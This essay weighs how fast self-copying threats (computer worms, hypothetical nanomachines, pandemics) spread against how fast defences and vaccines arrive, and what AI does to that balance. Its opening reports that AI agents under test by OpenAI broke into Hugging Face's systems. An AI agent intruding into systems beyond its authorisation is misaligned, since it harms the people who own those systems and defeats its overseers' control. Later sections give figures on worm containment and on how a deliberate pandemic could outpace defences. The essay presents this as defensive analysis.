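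Restricted release works well when a few organisations can protect many people. If a browser's maker repairs a flaw, an automatic update can reach most users within days. Restricted release does much less for the thousands of small companies and public bodies that aren't given access. They may have to defend themselves with open models, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The company, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. The attack also suggests that the large organisations with the newest capabilities won't always be the defenders.

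*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, so societies also need to become better at coping with harmful uses. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, focuses on the timing of this adaptation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

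Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely, partly by tracking advanced computer chips. She thinks this would fail because any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap, even though the best models keep getting more expensive. For example, AISI compared two models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost $12.50 a task, and an open model released five months later cost 28 cents.

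Toner compares the problem to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She does support temporary measures, such as delaying the release of open models, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, by letting defenders start before the first dangerous model exists.

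The buffer gives defenders warning, but it helps only if they can finish preparing before it ends. Seven months is plenty of time to update a browser, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every eight years will replace only about 7 per cent of it in that time. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, and says that she does not like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Somebody might also find a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. She limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that adapting would work against AI systems that escaped human control.

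Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. If open models caught up in biology within ten months, the longest any of them took on cyber tasks in 2025, that buffer had run out by early 2026. However, AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

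## Can any response keep up with a threat that copies itself?

A head start of a few months matters most against a self-propagating threat, because defenders who waste it may never catch up. Bombing a thousand cities takes a thousand bombs and some way to deliver them, but an attacker needs to release a contagious virus only once, because the people who catch it spread it without meaning to. The diffusion lag, which delays the wide use of most technologies by decades, hardly applies to such a weapon, though people still have to make and distribute most of the defences against it.

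### What doubling does to a delay

If the number of cases doubles every d days, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d),

where N₀ is the number at the start. Suppose doctors discover a new disease when 100 people have it, and cases double every three days. Growing from 100 to 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, takes about 26 doublings, or 79 days. A remedy that takes 100 days to develop and distribute would arrive three weeks too late. If cases doubled every ten days, the same growth would take about 263 days, and there would be only about 100,000 cases when the remedy arrived.

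A day's delay also does more harm as the outbreak grows. If cases start at 100 and double every three days, they rise by 26 per cent a day. Waiting one day adds 26 cases at the start, about 27,000 after a month and about 27 million after two months. By contrast, a city under ordinary bombardment loses roughly as much from a day's delay in the second month as in the first.

Discovering an outbreak when it is a thousandth of the size gains about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024:

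| Cases at discovery | Doubling time | Days until 8 billion cases | Cases when a 100-day remedy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 49 | everyone |
| 100 | 3 days | 79 | everyone |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 163 | 102 million |
| 100 | 10 days | 263 | 102,400 |

Early discovery gains 100 days against the slower disease and prevents more than 100 million cases. It gains only 30 days against the faster one, which is not enough. Even doctors who found the first patient would have only 99 days.

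Real epidemics slow before they reach everyone, because infected people increasingly meet others who already have the disease and because frightened people stay at home. The simplest model includes only the first effect, and assumes that everybody mixes at random and nobody recovers. In that model, half the world would have the faster disease by day 79 and 99 per cent by day 99, so even with the slowdown, the 100-day remedy would arrive too late to prevent most infections. Real epidemics usually slow sooner, but often only after a great many people have fallen ill.

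The value of a later remedy therefore depends largely on the defences already in place on the first day. If clean indoor air and stockpiled respirators lengthened the doubling time from three days to ten, the same 100-day remedy would arrive in time for nearly everybody.

### The Slammer worm

Computer worms provide some of the best measurements of this kind of growth. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without anybody needing to open a file, so it can spread far faster than a disease. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated its growth partly from the messages that reached an unused network in Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes,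 Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers. It infected at least 75,000 in all.

Going from one infected computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take less than two and a half minutes at 8.5 seconds each. Slammer took longer because its copies sent so many messages that they clogged the network and slowed one another down. An earlier worm, Code Red, infected about 359,000 computers in July 2001 but doubled only every 37 minutes, mainly because it had to wait for replies from the computers it tried.

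Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic it produced led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, also mention that data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. They thought the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had carried a malicious program or attacked more popular software.

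The human response was quick by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the channel that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected computers, since the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had gone quiet after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

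Yet Microsoft had already published a repair for the flaw on 24 July 2002, six months before the worm appeared. In its notice, *Buffer Overruns in SQL Server 2000 Resolution Service Could Enable Code Execution* (2002), Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told administrators to install the repair immediately. Three of the researchers who later measured Slammer had also predicted worms of this speed in a paper that summer. The repair was developed in time, but it had still not been fully deployed when the worm appeared.

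Some owners may not have known they were at risk, because the flawed software also came inside other products, including Microsoft's own programming tools. Others may have delayed because they also needed a separate fix to keep the database running normally. Such delays are ordinary and do little harm while nobody is exploiting the flaw. Once Slammer was spreading, anyone who hadn't installed the repair had at most a few minutes to do so.

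### How fast must containment be?

Repairing computers during an outbreak is usually too slow. After Code Red appeared, it took 16 days for the owners of most affected computers to fix the flaw, and thousands of machines still had it after six weeks. A quicker approach is containment, which blocks messages between infected and healthy computers without repairing either. Detecting a worm and recognising its messages is much easier than understanding the flaw it exploits, so a machine may be able to do it without human help.

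Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how fast and widely containment would have to work against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers among about 4.3 billion possible addresses. About one random attempt in 12,000 finds a vulnerable computer. At ten attempts a second, an infected computer takes about 20 minutes to find another vulnerable one. If all other computers start ignoring each infected computer sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

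The simulations showed the same threshold. When every computer took part and blocked infected machines within 20 minutes, the worm reached less than 1 per cent of the vulnerable computers in a day. If blocking took longer than 20 minutes, the worm would eventually infect them all.

Defenders had up to two hours if they could filter out the worm's code instead of blocking infected computers. One description of the code is enough to stop every copy, whereas each newly infected computer has to be blocked separately. A worm that rewrote itself for each victim, as one directed by AI agents might, would remove this advantage.

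Faster worms leave much less time. To stop a worm that made 100 attempts a second from reaching 10 per cent of vulnerable computers, defenders had to block infected machines within three minutes or begin filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to begin within about two minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 attempts a second early in its growth. Its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, which means each infected computer found a new victim about every 12 seconds. Blocking would have had to work within those 12 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an alert and approve a response.

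A fast response can still fail if the defence has gaps. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered out the slower worm after two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable computers in a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through them. But filtering by the top 100 providers still left about 0.3 per cent of routes open. A worm making 100 attempts a second could use those routes to infect at least 18 per cent of vulnerable computers, even if the providers reacted in under a second.

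These figures describe the internet of 2001 and a worm that tries addresses at random. Automatic updates, and home routers that block unexpected connections, have since made such worms less effective. But the simulation also favoured defenders by assuming that all participants learned of an infection at the same moment.

### Machines that copy themselves

Long before Slammer, in 1986, Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might reduce the living world to dust within days, and he wanted engineers to design defences ahead of time. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated how fast hypothetical machines of this kind could do so.

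He thought the smallest plausible machine would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, a single machine and its copies could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. Machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 places could cut that to about six hours.

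Heat is a much firmer limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines would take about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. If too many machines worked at once, they would cook the plants and animals they needed as raw material. The table gives his estimates for the final doubling, when the machines convert the second half of the living world. His simplified model of Earth starts at 8°C.

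| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Final doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

An attacker therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which Freitas thought was near the limit of what climate scientists could then detect promptly, would need about 20 months. Faster machines would produce more heat, so people would notice them sooner. In the slow case, defenders would have more than a year to respond, compared with ten minutes for Slammer.

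This reassuring result depends heavily on the energy figure. Drexler had suggested that nearly perfect machines might use as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and then the final doubling could take 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas considered this unlikely because nobody knew of a design that could do it. Even after billions of years of evolution, living things take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

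The long final stage would also begin when an enormous number of machines already existed. In an example where the Earth warms to 27°C, heat starts to limit growth only when the machines together weigh about 50 million tonnes. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months. By Freitas's own growth formula, machines released in enough places could reach those 50 million tonnes in under two hours.

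His fastest case is a dust of airborne machines that build copies of themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. If we ignore the time it needs to spread around the world, dust that started from one machine could block 1 per cent of sunlight after about 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. If people noticed only when sunlight fell by 1 per cent, they would have about three and a half hours to respond. Very sensitive dust monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount, but this would extend the warning only to about 14 hours because the dust would grow so fast.

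Freitas proposed cleaning the air with defensive machines that carried fine nets and could not copy themselves. If people launched 88 kilograms of them from each of a million places, about one per town, they could sweep the atmosphere in roughly a day. The defenders would have to make all 88,000 tonnes beforehand and keep them ready, since no factory could produce them in a few hours. Hal Finney (2000), in the mailing-list message *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could build the self-copying dust, because most large designs needed heavier atoms than the air supplies. Freitas also said that building it would be very difficult.

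Defenders have an advantage while hostile machines are copying themselves, because disabling a complicated machine usually takes less time than building one. If a defensive machine needs ten seconds to disable a hostile machine that copies itself every 100 seconds, defensive machines with a tenth of the hostile machines' total mass can keep the hostile machines from growing in number. But whoever controls the hostile machines could let them multiply quietly, then order them to stop copying and start destroying. After that, preparation is the only one of the defenders' advantages that still fully applies.

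Freitas concluded that careful monitoring should detect every scenario he examined in time for an effective response. Such monitoring might involve inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, which he estimated would take roughly a thousand billion billion tiny machines and as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. His conclusion therefore applies to a world that has already built both the monitors and the defences, with technology as good as the attacker's.

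Freitas and Ralph Merkle later admitted, in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They opposed a ban on the research, arguing that it would fail and would mostly slow the responsible people who might build the defences. Joy, the computer scientist who wanted to give up such research, had objected that a shield could malfunction and attack living things. Defences that can't copy themselves would reduce this danger, but they are harder to supply in large numbers.

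### Stopping growth without a cure

Anything that copies itself stops growing once each case causes, on average, fewer than one more. Suppose 100 people have a disease and each infects 0.8 others. They cause 80 more cases, those 80 cause 64, and so on, until the outbreak ends after about 500 cases in total, even without a cure. Several weak measures can be enough, because their effects multiply. If each case normally causes 2.5 others, and three independent measures each prevent 30 per cent of infections, the number falls to 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.86.

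Some of these measures can work as fast as the threat. A computer can limit how many new machines it contacts each second, which hardly affects most ordinary use. According to *Internet Quarantine*, if every computer had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. At a tenth of its speed, Slammer would have needed about 23 minutes for its first 16 doublings instead of just over two. People would still have been too slow to stop it, but automatic filters might have had time to work.

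Separation can also be automatic. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes products that test each computer before it joins a private network and reject it if it lacks the latest repairs. Scott Charney of Microsoft wanted internet providers to similarly cut off the public's infected computers until they were clean. A rule like this addresses the failure that let Slammer spread, because owners cannot put off the repair and stay connected.

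Diversity helps because a worm that exploits a flaw in one program can't infect a computer that runs another. Sotos, the physician who modelled how long civilisations might survive, thought that designed software was probably less varied than living things, and so easier to attack all at once. But diversity may help less against a very fast worm. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a group of fewer than 20,000 vulnerable computers in under an hour. Security experts had thought that groups of this size were fairly safe, because a random attempt would rarely reach a vulnerable computer.

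In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Each copy of the worm tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address within hours and registered it, which stopped most of the spread. This was partly luck, since he did not know what registering the address would do, and most attackers would not include such a switch.

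An automatic shut-off has to act before anybody can check the alarm, so a false alarm may cut off a hospital or a bank. After a few false alarms, people may also turn the system off. Blocking Slammer's channel was nearly harmless because little else used it. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

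With diseases, human decisions can be fast enough. In November 1918, influenza was spreading across the Pacific, and no cure or vaccine existed. The governor of American Samoa kept ships' passengers in quarantine, and nobody there is known to have died of the disease that year. The administrator of Western Samoa, less than 100 miles away, allowed passengers from an infected ship to land, and about a fifth of the population died.

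In 2003 health authorities stopped SARS, a dangerous lung disease, without a vaccine or a proven drug. Early in the outbreak, each patient infected roughly three others. Hospitals isolated patients, and officials traced and quarantined their contacts. The known chains of infection had ended by July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. Authorities had more time to act than they would with most diseases, because patients were usually most infectious several days after they fell ill.

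Covid-19 spread much more easily before people felt ill, so isolating patients once they had symptoms came too late to prevent many infections. A few countries with strict borders kept it out for a year or more, but most could only slow it down while they waited for a vaccine.

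## How quickly can medicine answer a new pandemic?

The first Covid-19 vaccine to pass a large trial came into use eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, its full set of genetic instructions. The previous record for a new vaccine, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. Even so, roughly six million people had died of Covid-19 by the time anyone outside a trial received the vaccine.

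### Where the eleven months went

The genome of the new coronavirus, sequenced by a Chinese team, appeared online on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine. It was an mRNA vaccine, which carries instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The designers could work from the genome, without a sample of the virus.

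| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and setting up a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Smaller trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Review by the American regulator | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

Tests on people took 245 of the 342 days. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine followed a similar path and finished slightly sooner. Britain authorised it on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December, 332 days after the genome appeared. (Russia and China had authorised vaccines earlier, but before large trials had shown that they worked.)

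Extra staff can't do much to speed up a large trial, because the researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Moderna gave its vaccine to half of about 30,000 volunteers and a dummy injection to the rest. Of the first 95 to fall ill, 90 had received the dummy injection and five the vaccine, so the vaccine had prevented about 94 per cent of cases (1 − 5/90). The researchers had enough cases within 16 weeks only because the virus was spreading widely in the United States. Some scientists proposed infecting vaccinated volunteers on purpose, which would have been quicker, but doctors had no reliable treatment for anyone who became seriously ill.

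Governments saved time by spending early. A company normally waits for good trial results before it makes a vaccine in bulk, but in 2020 the American government and others paid for production during the trials, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away.

The first drug shown to save the lives of Covid-19 patients was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used since around 1960. In March 2020 British researchers began testing existing drugs on patients in ordinary hospitals. After 89 days they announced that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They could go straight to a large trial because doctors already knew the drug's side effects.

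### The work that came before

The two-day design depended on decades of research. In 1990 scientists in Wisconsin injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded. But the body treats foreign mRNA as a sign of infection and responds with inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change to the mRNA prevents much of this response. Other researchers developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first medicine to use particles of this kind.

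Coronaviruses were also familiar, because two of them had already caused SARS and MERS. These viruses enter cells with a "spike" protein that changes shape in the process, and the best antibodies recognise its shape before the change. By 2017 researchers had found two small alterations that hold the MERS spike in that earlier shape, and Moderna's vaccine used the same two.

If we count from Karikó and Weissman's paper, the vaccine took 15 years rather than 11 months. Most of the development was done before anyone knew of the threat, which is what proponents of the argument from the lag hope for. This was partly luck, because nobody had set out to prepare for this particular virus. A vaccine against a virus from a little-studied family would probably have taken longer.

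### Deaths before and after the first dose

Distributing the vaccine took longer than developing it. A year after the first dose was given, 55.9 per cent of the world's population had received at least one, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). By then, about 69 per cent of people in rich countries were fully vaccinated, but fewer than 4 per cent in the poorest countries were.

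Watson and colleagues also estimated how many lives the vaccines saved in that year. They adjusted a model of the epidemic until it matched the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, and used it to estimate how easily the virus was spreading there at each date. Then they ran the model again with the same rates of contact but no vaccine, and counted the additional deaths. They did this once with official Covid-19 deaths and once with excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the normal number for the time of year. Excess deaths include many that official figures miss in countries with poor records.

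Covid-19 vaccines saved an estimated 14.4 million lives in their first year, based on official deaths. Based on excess deaths, they saved an estimated 19.8 million of the 31.4 million people who would otherwise have died that year. The excess-death estimate implies that about 6.4 million people died before the first dose, and another 11.6 million died in the year after it despite the vaccines. These figures exclude China.

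The estimate of lives saved is probably too high, because it assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without a vaccine. Many countries relaxed their restrictions because people were vaccinated, and would presumably have kept them otherwise. In 2025, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues used different assumptions, including lower death rates among the infected, and estimated that only about 2.5 million lives had been saved up to late 2024. Estimates vary widely, but even the lowest serious ones are in the millions.

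In the model, 79 per cent of the benefit came from protecting vaccinated people rather than from slowing the virus. So a vaccine that arrives too late to stop an epidemic can still prevent many of the deaths, as long as a lot of people have not yet caught the disease.

### When there is no vaccine after 40 years

Scientists isolated HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in 1983. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later no country has licensed one. The best result so far, reported in 2009, came from a trial in Thailand in which the vaccine reduced infections by about 31 per cent. Three later large trials failed between 2020 and 2023.

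HIV is a much harder target than the Covid-19 virus. It mutates quickly, even inside a single patient, and it inserts its genes into human cells, where the immune system can't find them. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so scientists have no successful immune response to imitate. Most people recover from Covid-19 without treatment, which strongly suggested in early 2020 that a vaccine was possible. Hepatitis C, which scientists identified in 1989, has no vaccine either, and the only vaccine against tuberculosis dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly.

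Researchers eventually found other countermeasures to HIV. Since 1996 combinations of drugs have kept people with the virus alive, and in 2025 the American regulator approved a twice-yearly injection, lenacapavir, that prevents nearly all infections. But the drug combinations came 15 years after doctors first described AIDS, and about 44 million people have died of it. People can also do a good deal to avoid HIV, because it doesn't spread through the air. They would have far less protection from an airborne virus that was as hard to vaccinate against.

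### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed cutting the time needed for a new vaccine to 100 days. The G7 and G20 governments supported this "100 Days Mission", which also covers tests and treatments.

The plan is to do as much as possible before the new disease appears. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, so that they could adapt one instead of starting again. Manufacturers would keep factories ready to switch products. CEPI also pays for "warm" trial sites, which have trained staff and equipment and can start a trial quickly. In October 2026, allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* reported that CEPI had added as much as $8.2 million for a network of these sites,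 beginning in West Africa.

A stockpile could save even more time. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models a vaccine against the whole group of viruses related to SARS, with each country storing enough for 40 to 80 per cent of the people eligible for it. Such a vaccine would be closer than an ordinary vaccine to a general-purpose defence, although it would be useless against influenza.

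Organisations disagree about when the 100 days begin. CEPI counts from when a new threat is identified. Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic* describes the goal as 100 days from the declaration of an international emergency. For Covid-19, that declaration came on 30 January 2020, 19 days after the virus's genome was published. If cases double every three days, they grow about 80-fold in 19 days.

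Neither version includes the weeks in which a virus spreads unnoticed, or the time needed to vaccinate everyone after the first doses are ready. If a Covid-19 vaccine had been ready on day 100 and distributed at the pace of the actual rollout, 56 per cent of the world would have had a first dose by about day 465.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what this would have achieved. They used an extended version of Watson and colleagues' model for 180 countries and territories, again excluding China, and assumed that vaccination began on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did. By the end of 2021, the earlier start would have prevented 8.33 million deaths, or 57 per cent of excess deaths in that period. Of these, 4.8 million would have been in lower-middle-income countries such as India, where vaccination came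 too late for the large 2021 wave.

They then varied their assumptions about whether countries had plenty of vaccine and health systems able to deliver it, and about how soon governments lifted restrictions such as school closures once enough people were vaccinated.

| Deaths prevented by the end of 2021 | Restrictions as in reality | Lifted gradually, schools first | Lifted within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
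| Vaccine in 100 days | 8.33 million | 7.12 million | 5.76 million |
| Also with more manufacturing and better health systems | 11.01 million | 10.30 million | 9.20 million |

A faster vaccine would have saved about 2.6 million fewer lives if governments had lifted restrictions quickly. More doses and better delivery would have more than made up for this. New Zealand, which largely kept the virus out while it waited for a vaccine, had only about 50 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021.

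These results are probably optimistic about vaccines. Barnsley and colleagues assumed that the vaccine would work and pass its trials in time. They also assumed that production could start in April 2020 at the pace it reached that December, after manufacturers had spent most of a year preparing. Their estimate is best read as the value of achieving the goal if it is reached. CEPI helped fund the study but had no part in the analysis.

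### A test in 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus. Scientists had known of this virus since an outbreak in Uganda in 2007, and a vaccine against the more common Zaire type of Ebola had been in use for years. Yet when the new outbreak began, nineteen years after the one in Uganda, no Bundibugyo vaccine had reached even early human trials, according to BioSpace's *Moderna partners with CEPI on Ebola vaccine efforts amid outbreak in Africa*.

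The laboratory work then went very fast. The University of Oxford adapted the technology of its Covid-19 vaccine, and its *EBOLA* (2026) announced the first injection of a volunteer on 24 July. The Serum Institute of India made doses within two weeks and stockpiled 620,000 before anyone knew whether they would work, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*, a progress report by IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the 100 Days Mission. Moderna's candidate vaccine had its first volunteer on 3 August.

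But no vaccine was ready for use by day 100, 23 August. Researchers began testing the Zaire vaccine against Bundibugyo in late October, hoping it would give some protection. The Oxford vaccine joined that trial on 30 November (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026).

| Milestone for the first vaccine designed against the virus | Covid-19, days after the genome | Bundibugyo, days after the declaration |
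|---|---|---|
| First injection of a volunteer | 65 | 70 |
| Start of a trial to see whether it prevents disease | 198 | 199 |
| First dose outside a trial | 332 | not reached by 1 December |

The two periods are measured from different events, so their close match is partly a coincidence. Still, six years of effort on faster vaccines had not visibly shortened the time needed to reach a large trial. Conditions in the Congo were much harder than in the United States. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes a remote region where people have attacked health workers and new patients are often missing from the lists of known contacts. A vaccine for that region may need to be quick to test as well as to design.

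The outbreak had caused 3,748 cases and 1,657 deaths by 1 August, according to UN News' *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (2026). By 29 November it had caused 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths. More than 4,400 people died between those dates, while almost all of the 620,000 doses were in storage. Nobody yet knows how well the vaccine works, so we can't say how many of them it would have saved. Ebola spreads mainly through close contact with the sick or dead, so cases took about six weeks to double in August and September. An airborne virus would have given researchers far less time.

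### Money for the next vaccine

In August 2025 the American health department announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly 500 million dollars. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections such as Covid-19 and influenza. Vaccinated people did often catch Covid-19, especially after the virus had mutated, but the vaccines were much better at preventing deaths. The department preferred vaccines made from whole killed viruses, which have a long record but are usually slower to adapt because manufacturers have to grow the virus first.

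Early in 2026, Moderna stopped investing in late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases, which BioSpace connects with the change in American policy. CEPI then offered up to 50 million dollars to support Moderna's work on Ebola. In September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of 240 million dollars from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain towards its plans for 2027 to 2031. These sums are small compared with the trillions of dollars that the last pandemic cost.

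IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) called the world's readiness increasingly fragile even before the Ebola outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reported the same month that, in IPPS's view, many regions could not meet the 100-day goal. The secretariat is temporary and will close in March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders.

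### If somebody starts the pandemic on purpose

A deliberate pandemic could be harder to stop than a natural one. An attacker might release a virus in several places at once, so that health officials faced many outbreaks before they had traced the first. The attacker could also look for a virus that existing vaccines and drugs don't work against, and might release another when a remedy for the first arrived. Microbes also evolve resistance to medicines in nature, but without anyone planning to defeat those medicines.

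Sotos (2021) claimed in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that the time scales of biology "greatly favor offense over defense", because microbes can spread widely before anyone develops and deploys a countermeasure. He added that repairing a living thing is harder than damaging it, and that defenders, unlike attackers, must make sure their products are safe. The Covid-19 timetable supports him on this last point, since testing took more than two-thirds of the time. He also pointed out that the Covid-19 virus could have been as hard to vaccinate against as HIV.

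However, his comparison starts when the microbe is already spreading. Before that, the attacker has to turn an idea into a working biological weapon, which the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo never managed. Biologists still can't reliably predict from a genome how well a new virus will spread among people, and an attacker can hardly run a large human trial to find out. These difficulties protect against small groups, but less so against governments with large secret laboratories. They may not last, because they depend on the current state of biology.

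Sotos's claim also applies much less to clean air and respirators, which people can have in place before anyone has identified the microbe. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for buildings during periods of high infection risk. It specifies about 20 litres of clean air a second for each person in a classroom, roughly three times the usual minimum. In a well-mixed room, tripling the clean air cuts the amount of airborne virus to roughly a third.

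The standard is voluntary, and many buildings fall far short of it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal spending, estimated that 41 per cent of school districts needed to replace or update the heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools. The protection can be bought, but most people don't yet have it where they work or study.

### Finding an outbreak sooner

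Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early, because many infected people shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever feeling ill. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no one had reported a case of paralysis. Health officials offered every child in the city aged one to nine an extra dose of vaccine that summer. They could act at once because the vaccine had existed for decades.

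Most sewage tests look only for viruses that scientists already know. To find a new one, a laboratory can instead read a large sample of all the genetic material in the sewage. This is expensive because very little of that material comes from any one human virus. Suppose a new virus supplies one in ten million of the genetic fragments in a city's sewage when 1 per cent of residents have recently caught it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about 100 from the virus. When only one resident in 10,000 has recently caught it, the laboratory will see about one, which is easy to miss. To notice the virus that early, it would have to read perhaps a hundred times as many fragments.

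Monitoring is patchy even for known viruses. The American sewage-monitoring programme, which began in 2020, has covered roughly 40 per cent of the population. In 2025 the government proposed cutting its budget from about 125 million dollars to 25 million. Many poorer countries test little or no sewage. IPPS judged that the outbreaks of 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, showed persistent weaknesses in early detection.

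A fast response also depends on laboratories sharing what they find. On 28 December 2019 a scientist in Beijing sent a nearly complete genome of the Covid-19 virus to a public American database. The database's staff asked for some missing technical details, received no reply, and did not publish the genome. Moderna's designers had to wait another two weeks for a genome, after which they needed only two days to design their vaccine.

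## Does artificial intelligence shorten the warning more than the response?

If AI had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, the vaccine would have arrived only two days sooner, because the other 340 days were spent on production, trials and review. Developing a weapon may involve far more design work that AI could speed up. AI might therefore bring dangerous technologies forward by years, but defences by much less.

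### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They count those years from the point when AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers. They think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades and could reach it much sooner.

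The argument starts from how much faster AI research effort grows than human research effort, which rises by about 4 per cent a year. Each year, efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies of AI models at the same level of ability, and the computing power for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase AI research effort 25-fold each year. So a year after AI matched the world's researchers, it would be doing about 25 times as much research as they do.

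Technology would speed up by less than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula from the economics of growth:

yearly growth of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4,

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and the power of 2.4 for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. To make technology grow ten times as fast, S first has to rise about 21.5 times, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, because discoveries get harder faster. Over ten years this comes to 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times as much research. If AI research effort grew only fivefold a year instead of 25-fold, it would still increase about ten million times in a decade.

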